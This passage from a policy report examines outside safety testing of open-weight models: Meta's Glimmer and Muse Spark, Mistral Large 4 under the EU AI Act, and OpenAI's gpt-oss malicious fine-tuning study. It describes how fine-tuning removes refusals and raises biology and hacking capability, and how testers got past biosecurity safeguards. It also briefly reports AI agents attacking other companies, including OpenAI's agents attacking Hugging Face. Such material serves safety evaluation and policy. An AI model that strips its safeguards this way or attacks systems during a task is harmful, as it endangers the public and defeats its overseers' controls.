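| Virology tasks (VCT) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 | 49.7 |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge (WMDP-Chem) | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 85.6 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 | 87.3 |

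Glimmer scores about as well as other models of its size and below Kimi K3 on every test. Arguing from marginal risk, Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to make new threats possible. Meta also ran tests on the obstacles that usually stop people from carrying out a chemical or biological attack, and reached the same conclusion.

The cyber rating has less evidence behind it. All else being equal, a model less capable than Muse Spark should be less dangerous, but Muse Spark's moderate rating was based partly on its refusals and on Meta's monitoring for misuse, and nobody monitors a model that people run on their own laptops. Glimmer is also built for coding and for long tasks with software tools, which take some of the same skills as hacking. Meta already had the cyber tests from April and could easily have rerun them on a model this small. The model card mentions no tests after malicious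 fine-tuning either.

The card names no outside evaluator. Some companies probably had Glimmer, or at least its technical details, before the public did. Hugging Face worked with Meta so that Hugging Face's software would support the model on release day. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, published an assessment that day, but it is unclear whether it tested the model before the release or in the hours after. The assessment included a score for openness, based on things such as the licence and how much Meta disclosed about its methods. Neither company is known to have tested Glimmer for dangerous capabilities.

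The lack of outside testing probably mattered little for biological weapons, because people could already download stronger models. Glimmer's small size lets more people run and fine-tune it, but it also makes testing after release easier, since a university group with one good graphics card could do some of it. Testers who have only a few weeks a year for early access to open models should spend them on a larger model.

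### The weights of Muse Spark

On 15 October, Meta published the weights of a larger model under the name Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), it is Muse Spark 1.2, an updated version of the model from April. In August, Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* had said its open release was on the way.

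Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company gave the model additional safety training because open weights bring considerations of their own. Meta evaluated the model under a newer set of rules, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and reported that it "met the thresholds" for release. It put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". The announcement names no outside tester, and there is no known outside safety test of these weights before their release.

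In April Meta had also launched the model before publishing its full report, but it could still have changed the model or taken it offline if a reader had found a serious mistake. In October the full report was due after a release that Meta could not reverse, so outside experts would read it too late to affect the decision.

The first Muse Spark was high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and Meta's announcement does not explain how a later version met the threshold for release without monitoring by Meta. Additional safety training alone would be a weak explanation, because fine-tuning can reverse it. Meta's partners supply convenient fine-tuning tools, though most customers will use them for ordinary purposes.

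Marginal risk is a better explanation. By October anyone could download Kimi K3, which beat the original Muse Spark on three of the six tests in the table and came within six points on the others. Meta's April report has similar evidence, comparing Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on the practical obstacles to an attack. The best of them scored 53.3% on chemical threats, against Muse Spark's 66.7%, and 56.3% on biological threats, against 50.0%. On carrying out an operation, both scored 92.0%.

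Relying on marginal risk here has two problems. The figures describe the first Muse Spark, and version 1.2 is presumably more capable. The argument also lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone else. Once one company publishes a model with a dangerous capability, its competitors can truthfully say that their releases add little risk, even if nobody outside the companies tested the first model before it came out.

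The need for expensive hardware also gives less protection than it used to. Meta advertised that Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. These machines are costly, but a small group could buy them without attracting attention. Several companies also offered the model through their own APIs from the first day. Fine-tuning a model of this size takes considerably more computing power than running it, so removing its safeguards may require better equipment than using the altered version.

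An outside evaluator could have helped Meta with all of these questions before October. It could have fine-tuned the weights on hazardous material, repeated the biological tests, and compared the results with those of Kimi K3 after the same fine-tuning. Customers could apparently use Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model before then, but they would have been testing it without the additional safety training and could not have fine-tuned it freely.

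### The case for openness

On the day Meta released Glimmer, Zuckerberg published a long essay arguing for an approach to AI with "balance of power as the foundation of safety". On this view, the greater danger is that a few companies control the most powerful systems, and open weights reduce that danger by letting everyone else have them too. An analyst at Constellation Research, which quoted the essay, suspected that Zuckerberg simply wanted to join the other AI executives who write long essays about the future of humanity.

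Zuckerberg also appealed to competition with China. According to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), he complained that American developers face many more restrictions on training data than foreign ones and asked the government to reduce them. He did not think restricting access to foreign open models would work. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* quotes him defending distillation, the use of a powerful model to train a smaller one, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

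The argument about balance had gained some support that July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because the closed models restricted cybersecurity work. Without open models, it would have faced an attack involving one of the best closed models, and its own tools would not have helped it respond. Meta also says open releases let safety researchers outside the big companies make progress.

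Critics who want mandatory reviews, such as Dario Amodei, can accept much of this. A strong model would still help defenders if testers had examined it for a month first. The argument from balance is also stronger for some dangers than for others. In cybersecurity, a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find and fix the flaws. A biological attack can spread before anyone has a vaccine, and giving the victims the same model would do little to stop it. Nothing Zuckerberg said about training data or concentrated power is a reason to keep outside testers away from a model before its release. His best argument against mandatory testing would be that a government able to delay a release could abuse that power, but this doesn't apply to a private evaluator that Meta chooses.

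### Directors who approve the criteria

Zuckerberg did offer one new check. Meta's independent directors, board members who do not work for the company, would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. Meta would then evaluate its models against those criteria, according to SiliconANGLE.

This would take part of the decision away from executives under pressure to ship a product. In April the same small group of managers oversaw the risk assessment and signed off on the result. A board that had approved a written standard in advance could at least ask whether a model met it.

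The directors would approve the criteria, but company staff would still choose the tests, run them and report the scores. Directors seldom have the expertise to notice when an evaluator has failed to draw out a capability. Zuckerberg also controls a majority of the votes at Meta's shareholder meetings, so the directors owe their seats to him. They would be in a stronger position if the criteria required testing by an outside evaluator who was allowed to fine-tune the model and publish the results. The reports of Zuckerberg's plan mention no such requirement.

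The plan could soon apply to Meta's newest models. On 12 October, three days before it published the Muse Spark weights, Meta released the *Muse Wonder* (2026) series through its API and coding product, and called the models its most capable yet. It again could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, but rated the risk as moderate or lower with them, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). At launch, Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights, as Constantin noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (2026). If Meta wants to publish them, the directors' criteria will have to specify whether safeguards that users can remove count towards the risk rating.

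## Mistral and the European Union's AI Act

Unlike the United States and Britain, the European Union has a law that lets a regulator demand access to an AI model. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers both open-weight and closed models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) through its AI Office. Mistral, Europe's leading developer of open-weight models, says that governments tested its largest model, Mistral Large 4, before it published the weights in October 2026.

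### Mistral's promises and its documents

Mistral backed the Bletchley statement on government testing in 2023 and signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. It has also signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A company can endorse all three without giving anyone a model to test, so these endorsements are not evidence that an institute has had early access.

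Mistral's documents for its earlier models contain little information about who tested them. Mistral released Mistral Large 3, which has 673 billion parameters, in December 2025. The company now publishes a technical sheet for each model because of the AI Act, but the sheet for Large 3 mentions only a "proprietary combination of methods" for filtering data, limiting overfitting and evaluating safety, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral 3*. That phrase could refer to tests by Mistral's own staff, by outsiders or by both.

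France has had an evaluation institute, INESIA, since early 2025. Press accounts of Large 4 mention "state authorities" but name neither INESIA nor UK AISI. Mistral may have private arrangements with either. Mistral also signed an agreement with France's Ministry of Armed Forces in January, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, so part of the French state could be trying its models as a customer. Testing whether a model meets a customer's needs is different from testing whether it would help an attacker.

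### Which models face the strictest rules

Under the AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, inform companies that build the model into their products, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, including by adversarial testing (organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse a model), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

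The Act presumes that a model belongs in this stricter group if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the group because of its capabilities or reach. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* lists other factors that may influence systemic risk under the Act, including how the developer releases a model and whether users can remove its safeguards. Both factors make an open-weight model look riskier than the same model behind an API.

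Developers plan how much computing power to use, so they usually know before training ends that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold. The Act's preamble says that early notice is especially important for models due for open-source release, because the rules may be harder to enforce afterwards. The Commission should therefore learn of a large open-weight model before anyone can download it, but the notification does not include the model itself.

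The Act exempts open-source models without systemic risk from some duties, including technical documentation and, for developers outside the EU, appointing a representative there. Many open-weight models would not qualify regardless of risk, because the exemption requires a free and open-source licence. Mistral Large 4's licence requires companies to buy a separate commercial licence before offering the model to others as a service, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The Commission's guidelines treat such a condition as a reason to refuse the exemption.

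On its legal pages, Mistral classes Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk. It gives the same label to three versions of its Medium 3 model, the latest from April 2026. If the labels are right, the Act did not oblige Mistral to test any of these models for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders cannot easily check the labels. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from CRFM, a Stanford University centre that scores developers on what they disclose, found no information on the computing power or hardware behind Medium 3.

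### When the Commission can test a model itself

The Commission would normally begin by asking for documents under Article 91 of the Act. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, even if it does not suspect a breach. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt such an investigation by sending an alert, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests.

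The European Commission can request access to a model through an API or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to include the weights, though it does not mention them. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission probably cannot use Article 92 before a model reaches the market, though the Act is not explicit on this point. The Act's definition of general-purpose models excludes those still in research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Developers must assess a model's risks before launch, and the Commission can ask to discuss that work with them, but a developer would have a strong legal argument for declining to hand over an unreleased model.

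The Commission can demand access to a model once it is on the EU market, which happens when its developer first supplies it there in any form. In a staged release, where the developer offers the model through an API in Europe but holds back the weights, the Commission can therefore demand access while the weights are still private. If the developer publishes the weights on the first day, the Commission's power begins too late to prevent their release.

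Even with a staged release, the Commission would have to act quickly. Before evaluating a model, it must consult a board of representatives from the member states, and any request for access must give reasons and set a deadline. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models. If the weights followed the API by two or three weeks, they would probably be out before an evaluation produced results.

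Once the weights are public, the Commission can download them like anyone else. Article 92 is then useful mainly for getting what the download leaves out, such as source code. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawing a closed model would end the service in Europe, but withdrawing open weights would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

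### Outside evaluators in the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to test models with systemic risk but lets them do all the testing themselves. The Code of Practice goes further, but signing it is voluntary. A company that does not sign must show some other way that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models have systemic risk.

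Companies that follow this chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each such model, in addition to their own testing. The Code allows two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment.
- The company looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

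The exception for similar models saves companies from repeating the same tests after every small update. Companies could also misuse it, because they judge the similarity themselves. If a company judges wrongly, the outside evaluators most likely to notice the mistake won't test the model. The exception for companies that search for qualified evaluators and find none may matter most for biological weapons, since few organisations have both the expertise and the security to test for them.

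The Code takes some account of open weights. It requires safeguards to withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, to a degree that reflects how the company releases the model. This is hard for open-weight models because fine-tuning easily undoes safety training. After launch, companies must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights is one accepted way to do this. Developers of open-weight models can therefore meet much of this requirement by releasing the model as planned, but that does not help evaluators test it before release.

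The companies must also give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and tests, usually by the time the model goes on the market. If a company offers the model only as a hosted service at first, the office can use the report to raise questions about the model before the weights are released. If the company releases the weights on the first day, the office can only use the report to learn what the company has already decided.

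According to Arab48, the signatories include Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and the first published list of signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer. The best-known publishers of open weights outside Europe had thus not signed the only document that includes a promise of independent testing.

### Developers outside Europe

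The Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for it. Under the Commission's guidelines, offering a model for download from a public repository counts as putting it on the market. A Chinese or American company that publishes weights worldwide on Hugging Face therefore has the same duties as Mistral. It must also appoint a representative in the EU, unless the open-source exemption covers its model.

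A developer can exclude Europe in its licence, but under the guidelines, a business that builds the model into a product for the EU anyway may take on the developer's duties. As a rule of thumb, someone who modifies a model takes on such duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who uploads a version without safeguards would usually have no duties as its developer.

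Foreign open-weight models also reach European customers through European companies. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* reported that Mistral began offering other developers' models in August, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Hosting a model does not normally make Mistral its developer under the Act, so the duty to evaluate GLM-5.3 would remain with Z.ai. The Commission might have trouble collecting a fine from a developer with no staff or revenue in Europe, and would find it easier to put pressure on one that sells its models there.

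### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission has less power over older open-weight models that people still use.

The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the AI Act on 29 August, when it sent two sets of formal information requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. It required them to explain how they complied with copyright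 rules.

Arab48 instead describes the 30-odd companies' replies as being about safety. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably right, which would mean that the Commission questioned only some of these companies about safety. Neither account gives the number of companies that received questions about outside evaluators.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She did not name the Chinese companies in that report, and it is unclear whether the Commission asked them about safety, copyright or both. The requests followed incidents in which AI agents had attacked other companies during tests. Virkkunen also saw a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products without testing them enough.

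No evaluation of any model under Article 92 is publicly known. The Commission told reporters that it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI, which mainly sell closed models, about its planned test environments. Preparing for open-weight models as well would make sense, because the Commission could practise on published weights without asking for access and would then be better prepared to test the next model during a hosted preview.

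### Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on its API on 6 October 2026. Journal du Net gave 27 October as the release date for the weights, while Mistral promised in its announcement to release them by the end of the month. They appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, 17 working days after the preview began. The European code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

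Customers of the public API used a monitored version that automatically blocked malicious requests. Mistral also planned a private API through which selected cybersecurity companies and state authorities could test the model's cyber capabilities in more depth before the public release. They would get a less restricted version with extended cyber capabilities, according to Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra*. Such a version is closer to what an attacker would have after removing the safeguards. None of the accounts mentions permission to fine-tune the model or inspect its weights.

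The testing does seem to have happened. In CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*, Mistral said that the released model was an upgrade made after testing with governments and corporate users, and that this testing had helped improve its performance. That sounds at least partly like product feedback. Mistral has not named the governments, and no public account describes their methods, what they found or whether a bad result could have delayed the release of the weights. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* (the model's nickname) reported that the weights would follow once security tests were complete, which suggests that the tests had some influence on the release.

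The testers also had an unfinished model. Mistral was still training it through reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards for good answers, and expected the released version to score higher. Results from early October could therefore understate the capabilities of the model people downloaded on the 29th. Mistral could have avoided this by giving its partners the final weights a week or two before everyone else, but it has not said whether it did.

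Artificial Analysis also tested the preview and published its scores before the weights came out. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports the results on three cybersecurity tests:

| Model | Weights at the time | CyberGym-E2E-AA | CWE-Bench-AA | DeepsecBench-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | Not yet public | 82% | 51% | 16% |
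| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Public | 79% | 63% | 26% |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | Public | 74% | 56% | 20% |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 0% | 63% | 37% |

GPT-6 Astra declined some of the tasks, so its zero reflects its safeguards more than its ability. Large 4 did best on CyberGym, which involves reproducing and patching a real software vulnerability, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*. It trailed both Chinese models on the other two tests. On these figures, Large 4's release added only a little to what attackers could already download. But the figures are for the preview and do not show how the model would perform after someone fine-tuned it for hacking.

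Mistral reported that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, which it called the highest rate measured among open models. The figure applies only to the unmodified model. Mistral acknowledged that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and said it had adapted the safeguards accordingly. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told CNA that once the model is out, "it's impossible to contain access".

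Mistral sees this as an advantage for defenders. Its chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, told Journal du Net that customers sometimes can't defend their systems with closed models because they have little or no access to them, but that they could use Large 4 without limits. Security work often starts with proving that a flaw is real, which closed models may refuse to do. This is a good reason to give defenders the model, and Mistral's private API gave some of them access before attackers could download it. The American executive order of June 2026 provides for similar early access for trusted partners.

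Mistral has not made clear whether Large 4 counts as a model with systemic risk, according to news.at. The available figures allow two rough estimates. The Tribune reports that Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and Clubic that the training took two months. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so at full speed for 60 days:

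3,800 × (2.5 × 10^15) × (5.2 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP

Large training runs often achieve 30% to 40% of the chips' maximum speed. At that rate, training Large 4 would have taken 1.5 to 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations, which is above the Act's threshold, if Mistral used all the chips for the whole period.

The other estimate starts from the model's size. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Large 4 uses about 50 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, so it would reach 10^25 operations after about 33 trillion tokens. That is near the upper end of what developers of similar models have reported, and reinforcement learning would add more operations. Large 4 is therefore close to the threshold and may well be over it.

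If Large 4 is over the threshold, Mistral had to notify the Commission and assess the model's risks before the preview opened on 6 October. The Code also required it to use independent evaluators unless an exception applied. Mistral could have done this without the public knowing, because the full report goes to the AI Office and the Code requires companies to publish a summary only when necessary to deal with the risks. If Large 4 is under the threshold and the Commission has not classified it as a systemic risk for other reasons, Mistral gave governments early access that the law did not require.

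Press accounts of the private API cover cyber capabilities and do not mention tests for biological or chemical weapons. Mistral also says that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, tests open and closed models to understand their cyber capabilities. It is unclear whether ENISA had access to Large 4 before its release. In early October, Mistral was planning a major update within two months, which would be the basis for its next models. Any evaluator who had tested the October version would have to test again.

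## OpenAI's gpt-oss: outside review before the weights came out

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, and disclosed far more about their outside scrutiny than Mistral did about its own models. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre graphics card. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI trained copies of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as it could make them, and asked three outside parties to criticise the experiment.

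### Training the model as an attacker would

Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these figures describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. They therefore altered a nearly finished gpt-oss-120b themselves, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

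The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning tools, which are probably better than anything a real attacker would have. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused, and found that they could do this without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version for biology, using web browsing and specialist data, and another for hacking, using practice challenges. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from a dangerous level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

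The researchers wanted to know how close the altered models came to "High" capability under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The table combines their biology results with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | gpt-oss-120b after malicious fine-tuning |
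|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers on the stages of a biological attack | About 20% | Above the experts (the released version scored zero because it refused) |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong individual expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below the median expert |
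| TroubleshootingBench | Finding mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the strong expert |

OpenAI had already judged o3, one of its closed models, to be below High. Wallace and colleagues found that the biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of biotechnology, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek's open model R1-0528 with browsing.

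Fine-tuning for hacking achieved much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. With 12 attempts allowed per challenge, it still scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges. No model completed an attack unaided on any of five simulated networks. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals gained nothing. The model failed mostly because it managed time badly, misused its tools or stopped too soon. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching public source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

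They also checked one of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, but not before training o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After the same training to stop them refusing requests, the two models did about equally well on biology, so the reduction seems to have had little effect. More thorough filtering, of the kind O'Brien and colleagues tried, may work better.

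These experiments could underestimate the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their agent software was simple, and that they did not put the filtered biology text back into the model. Most of their tests are also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and a written test cannot show whether someone could carry out a procedure in a laboratory.

### What the reviewers got and what they changed

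The three outside reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who studies AI agents that exploit software flaws. OpenAI says they received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and methods, and had an hour to question the researchers. The results they saw at this stage came from a trial run on o4-mini. METR (2025) reports that it also read transcripts of o4-mini's tests. It reviewed OpenAI's methods and results but does not report testing gpt-oss itself.

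OpenAI later called the review a "multi-week process" in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), but neither OpenAI nor METR has given the number of days. According to METR, recommendations had to be ones that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. They also had to concern catastrophic risk and propose either further tests or better elicitation (ways of drawing out what the model can do). An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited ideas for safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

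METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. In METR's view, OpenAI carried out five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth. METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17, but the table in METR's account adds up to eight. OpenAI published only combined figures for the three reviewers, which show that it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's. If 17 of the 22 recommendations came from METR, the other two reviewers made only five, yet they would have to account for six urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged or relabelled some. On any count, it adopted about half of the recommendations and most of the urgent ones.

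The most useful advice concerned ProtocolQA. METR noticed that it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so whether a model counted as High could depend heavily on it. METR asked OpenAI to check the test and to train the model on similar problems. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and ran every model again. OpenAI also added training data on faulty protocols and wrote TroubleshootingBench, whose 52 protocols come from scientists' own laboratory work and are not available online. No model reached the threshold on the new test either, which made the conclusion less dependent on ProtocolQA.

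OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. It declined to let the model submit the best of several attempts in every evaluation, because partial experiments suggested this would help little. It kept ProtocolQA, which a reviewer had suggested dropping as an imperfect measure of real laboratory work. It also declined to estimate how far an open model could fill in answers that closed models refuse to give, since closed models seldom refused the harmless questions in most of its tests.

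METR's one remaining dissatisfaction was that OpenAI has not published the scores at which it would classify a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR could therefore judge the quality of the tests, but could not check how far the results were from those thresholds.

OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's account, which came out eleven weeks after the weights. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the draft and the published paper because the company treats drafts as confidential. The comparison was about the missing thresholds, which METR was still unhappy about, so readers lost some of the evidence on that issue.

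### Reviewing evidence and testing the model

SecureBio tested the model, including a maliciously fine-tuned version. It used standard benchmarks, longer biological design problems and tasks for AI agents, and had people try to draw out dangerous answers by hand. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found that the fine-tuned model generally did better than an unmodified R1-0528 but was less reliable and less thorough than o3.

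An outside reviewer of a developer's evidence can find mistakes in an experiment's design, as METR did when it asked OpenAI to separate questions the model refused from questions it could not answer. The developer can then repeat the work with computing power that the reviewer doesn't have. But a reviewer sees only what the developer chooses to share and may never learn about a run that went wrong. Before the release, METR had transcripts from o4-mini, so it had little chance of noticing anything peculiar to gpt-oss.

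An evaluator who tests the model can ask questions the developer never thought of and doesn't have to rely on the developer's choice of results. But the evaluator can still easily misjudge the model. A tester given only the ordinary version of gpt-oss would have recorded a zero on Gryphon Free Response, even though people with the weights could bring the model above expert level. A tester with a small budget could remove the refusals but might not be able to match the biology training, and would then underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

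OpenAI gives a similar reason for asking most of its reviewers to examine methods. Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise to fine-tune on this scale, so OpenAI thought outside tests were unlikely to reveal the worst case. This explains why METR did not repeat the training, but it is a weaker reason for METR not to test the fine-tuned model. Running such a model takes far less computing power than training it, and SecureBio did test it. For GPT-5, a closed model released the same month, OpenAI gave outside organisations early versions to test, some with fewer safeguards.

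The developer could do the expensive fine-tuning, let outsiders criticise the method, and then give them the fine-tuned model to test as they like. OpenAI and SecureBio came close to this in biology. In cybersecurity, no outside test of the fine-tuned gpt-oss before release is publicly known.

### No known government testing

OpenAI had an agreement with CAISI and worked with UK AISI, but there is no public record that either institute had early access to gpt-oss. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (September 2025), OpenAI's account of that work, covers ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 but does not mention gpt-oss. Either institute may have tested it privately. CAISI did use the model after its release, for comparison in an evaluation of DeepSeek.

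Both institutes were working closely with OpenAI in the months before the weights came out. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a closed product that operates a computer for its user. It found two security flaws that attackers could combine with agent hijacking to take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI had been attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse since May, with access to model versions that did not refuse requests and to the reasoning of the models that monitor users. It reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities. By the end, developing an attack that got past the whole system required sophisticated methods and set off many warnings.

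Much of this work would not have helped with gpt-oss, because people who download the weights can run the model without the monitoring. But UK AISI already had biosecurity specialists working with OpenAI's unrestricted models, and they could presumably have tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss too.

### Comparing a release with what is already available

Before publishing the weights, OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss could reach High capability and whether it would add much to what people could already do with other open models. Wallace and colleagues explain that they emphasized the second question more than in earlier releases because the company could do so little after publication. They concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them.

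The second answer depended partly on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, which the fine-tuned model generally beat in SecureBio's tests. Partway through, Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI found that both were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, so releasing gpt-oss would add less risk than it would have before those models came out.

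One objection is that each release can be used to justify the next. Suppose five developers in turn publish models that score four points higher than the best open model before them, about the margin by which gpt-oss beat R1-0528 on SecureBio's tests. Each developer can truthfully report a small increase, but the fifth model scores 20 points above the open model they started from. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could bring open models to High or even critical levels without any clear jump, and they want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

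One defense of the comparison is that a developer is responsible only for the risk it adds. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, attackers could still have used Kimi K2, while researchers and companies that wanted an American open model would have gone without one. This argument is good for a single decision but works less well as a rule for the whole industry, because each release also makes the next one easier to defend. A developer that knows its competitors reason the same way should count some of that effect as part of the risk it adds.

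Test scores also leave out part of the added risk, because two models with equal scores may differ a good deal in how many attackers can use them. R1-0528 and Kimi K2 are several times the size of gpt-oss-120b, so more people can afford to run and modify OpenAI's model. Wallace and colleagues mention ease of fine-tuning among the factors they did not measure.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the competing models for harm, and it ran most of the comparisons without giving those models a browser, so gpt-oss probably looked more dangerous by comparison than it was. OpenAI therefore compared its worst case with a baseline that was too low, and the tests don't show how dangerous the other models would have been after the same treatment.

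An absolute limit would stop a series of small steps from continuing indefinitely, and the High threshold could serve as one. But while OpenAI keeps its thresholds private, outsiders cannot tell how close an open model is to the limit or whether the company has moved it. METR would prefer that developers publish fixed thresholds, or at least show outside reviewers any changes before testing begins.

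### American open-weight releases since gpt-oss

OpenAI did not repeat the experiment for gpt-oss-safeguard, a later pair of open-weight models that sort content according to a written policy. It reasoned that the earlier worst-case results still applied because it had fine-tuned these models from gpt-oss without adding biological or cybersecurity data. That seems fair, since an attacker could start from the original weights anyway. A stronger open model would need new tests. OpenAI labelled none of the releases it listed from 22 September to 4 November 2026 as open-weight, and it is unclear whether the company released any open-weight models earlier that year.

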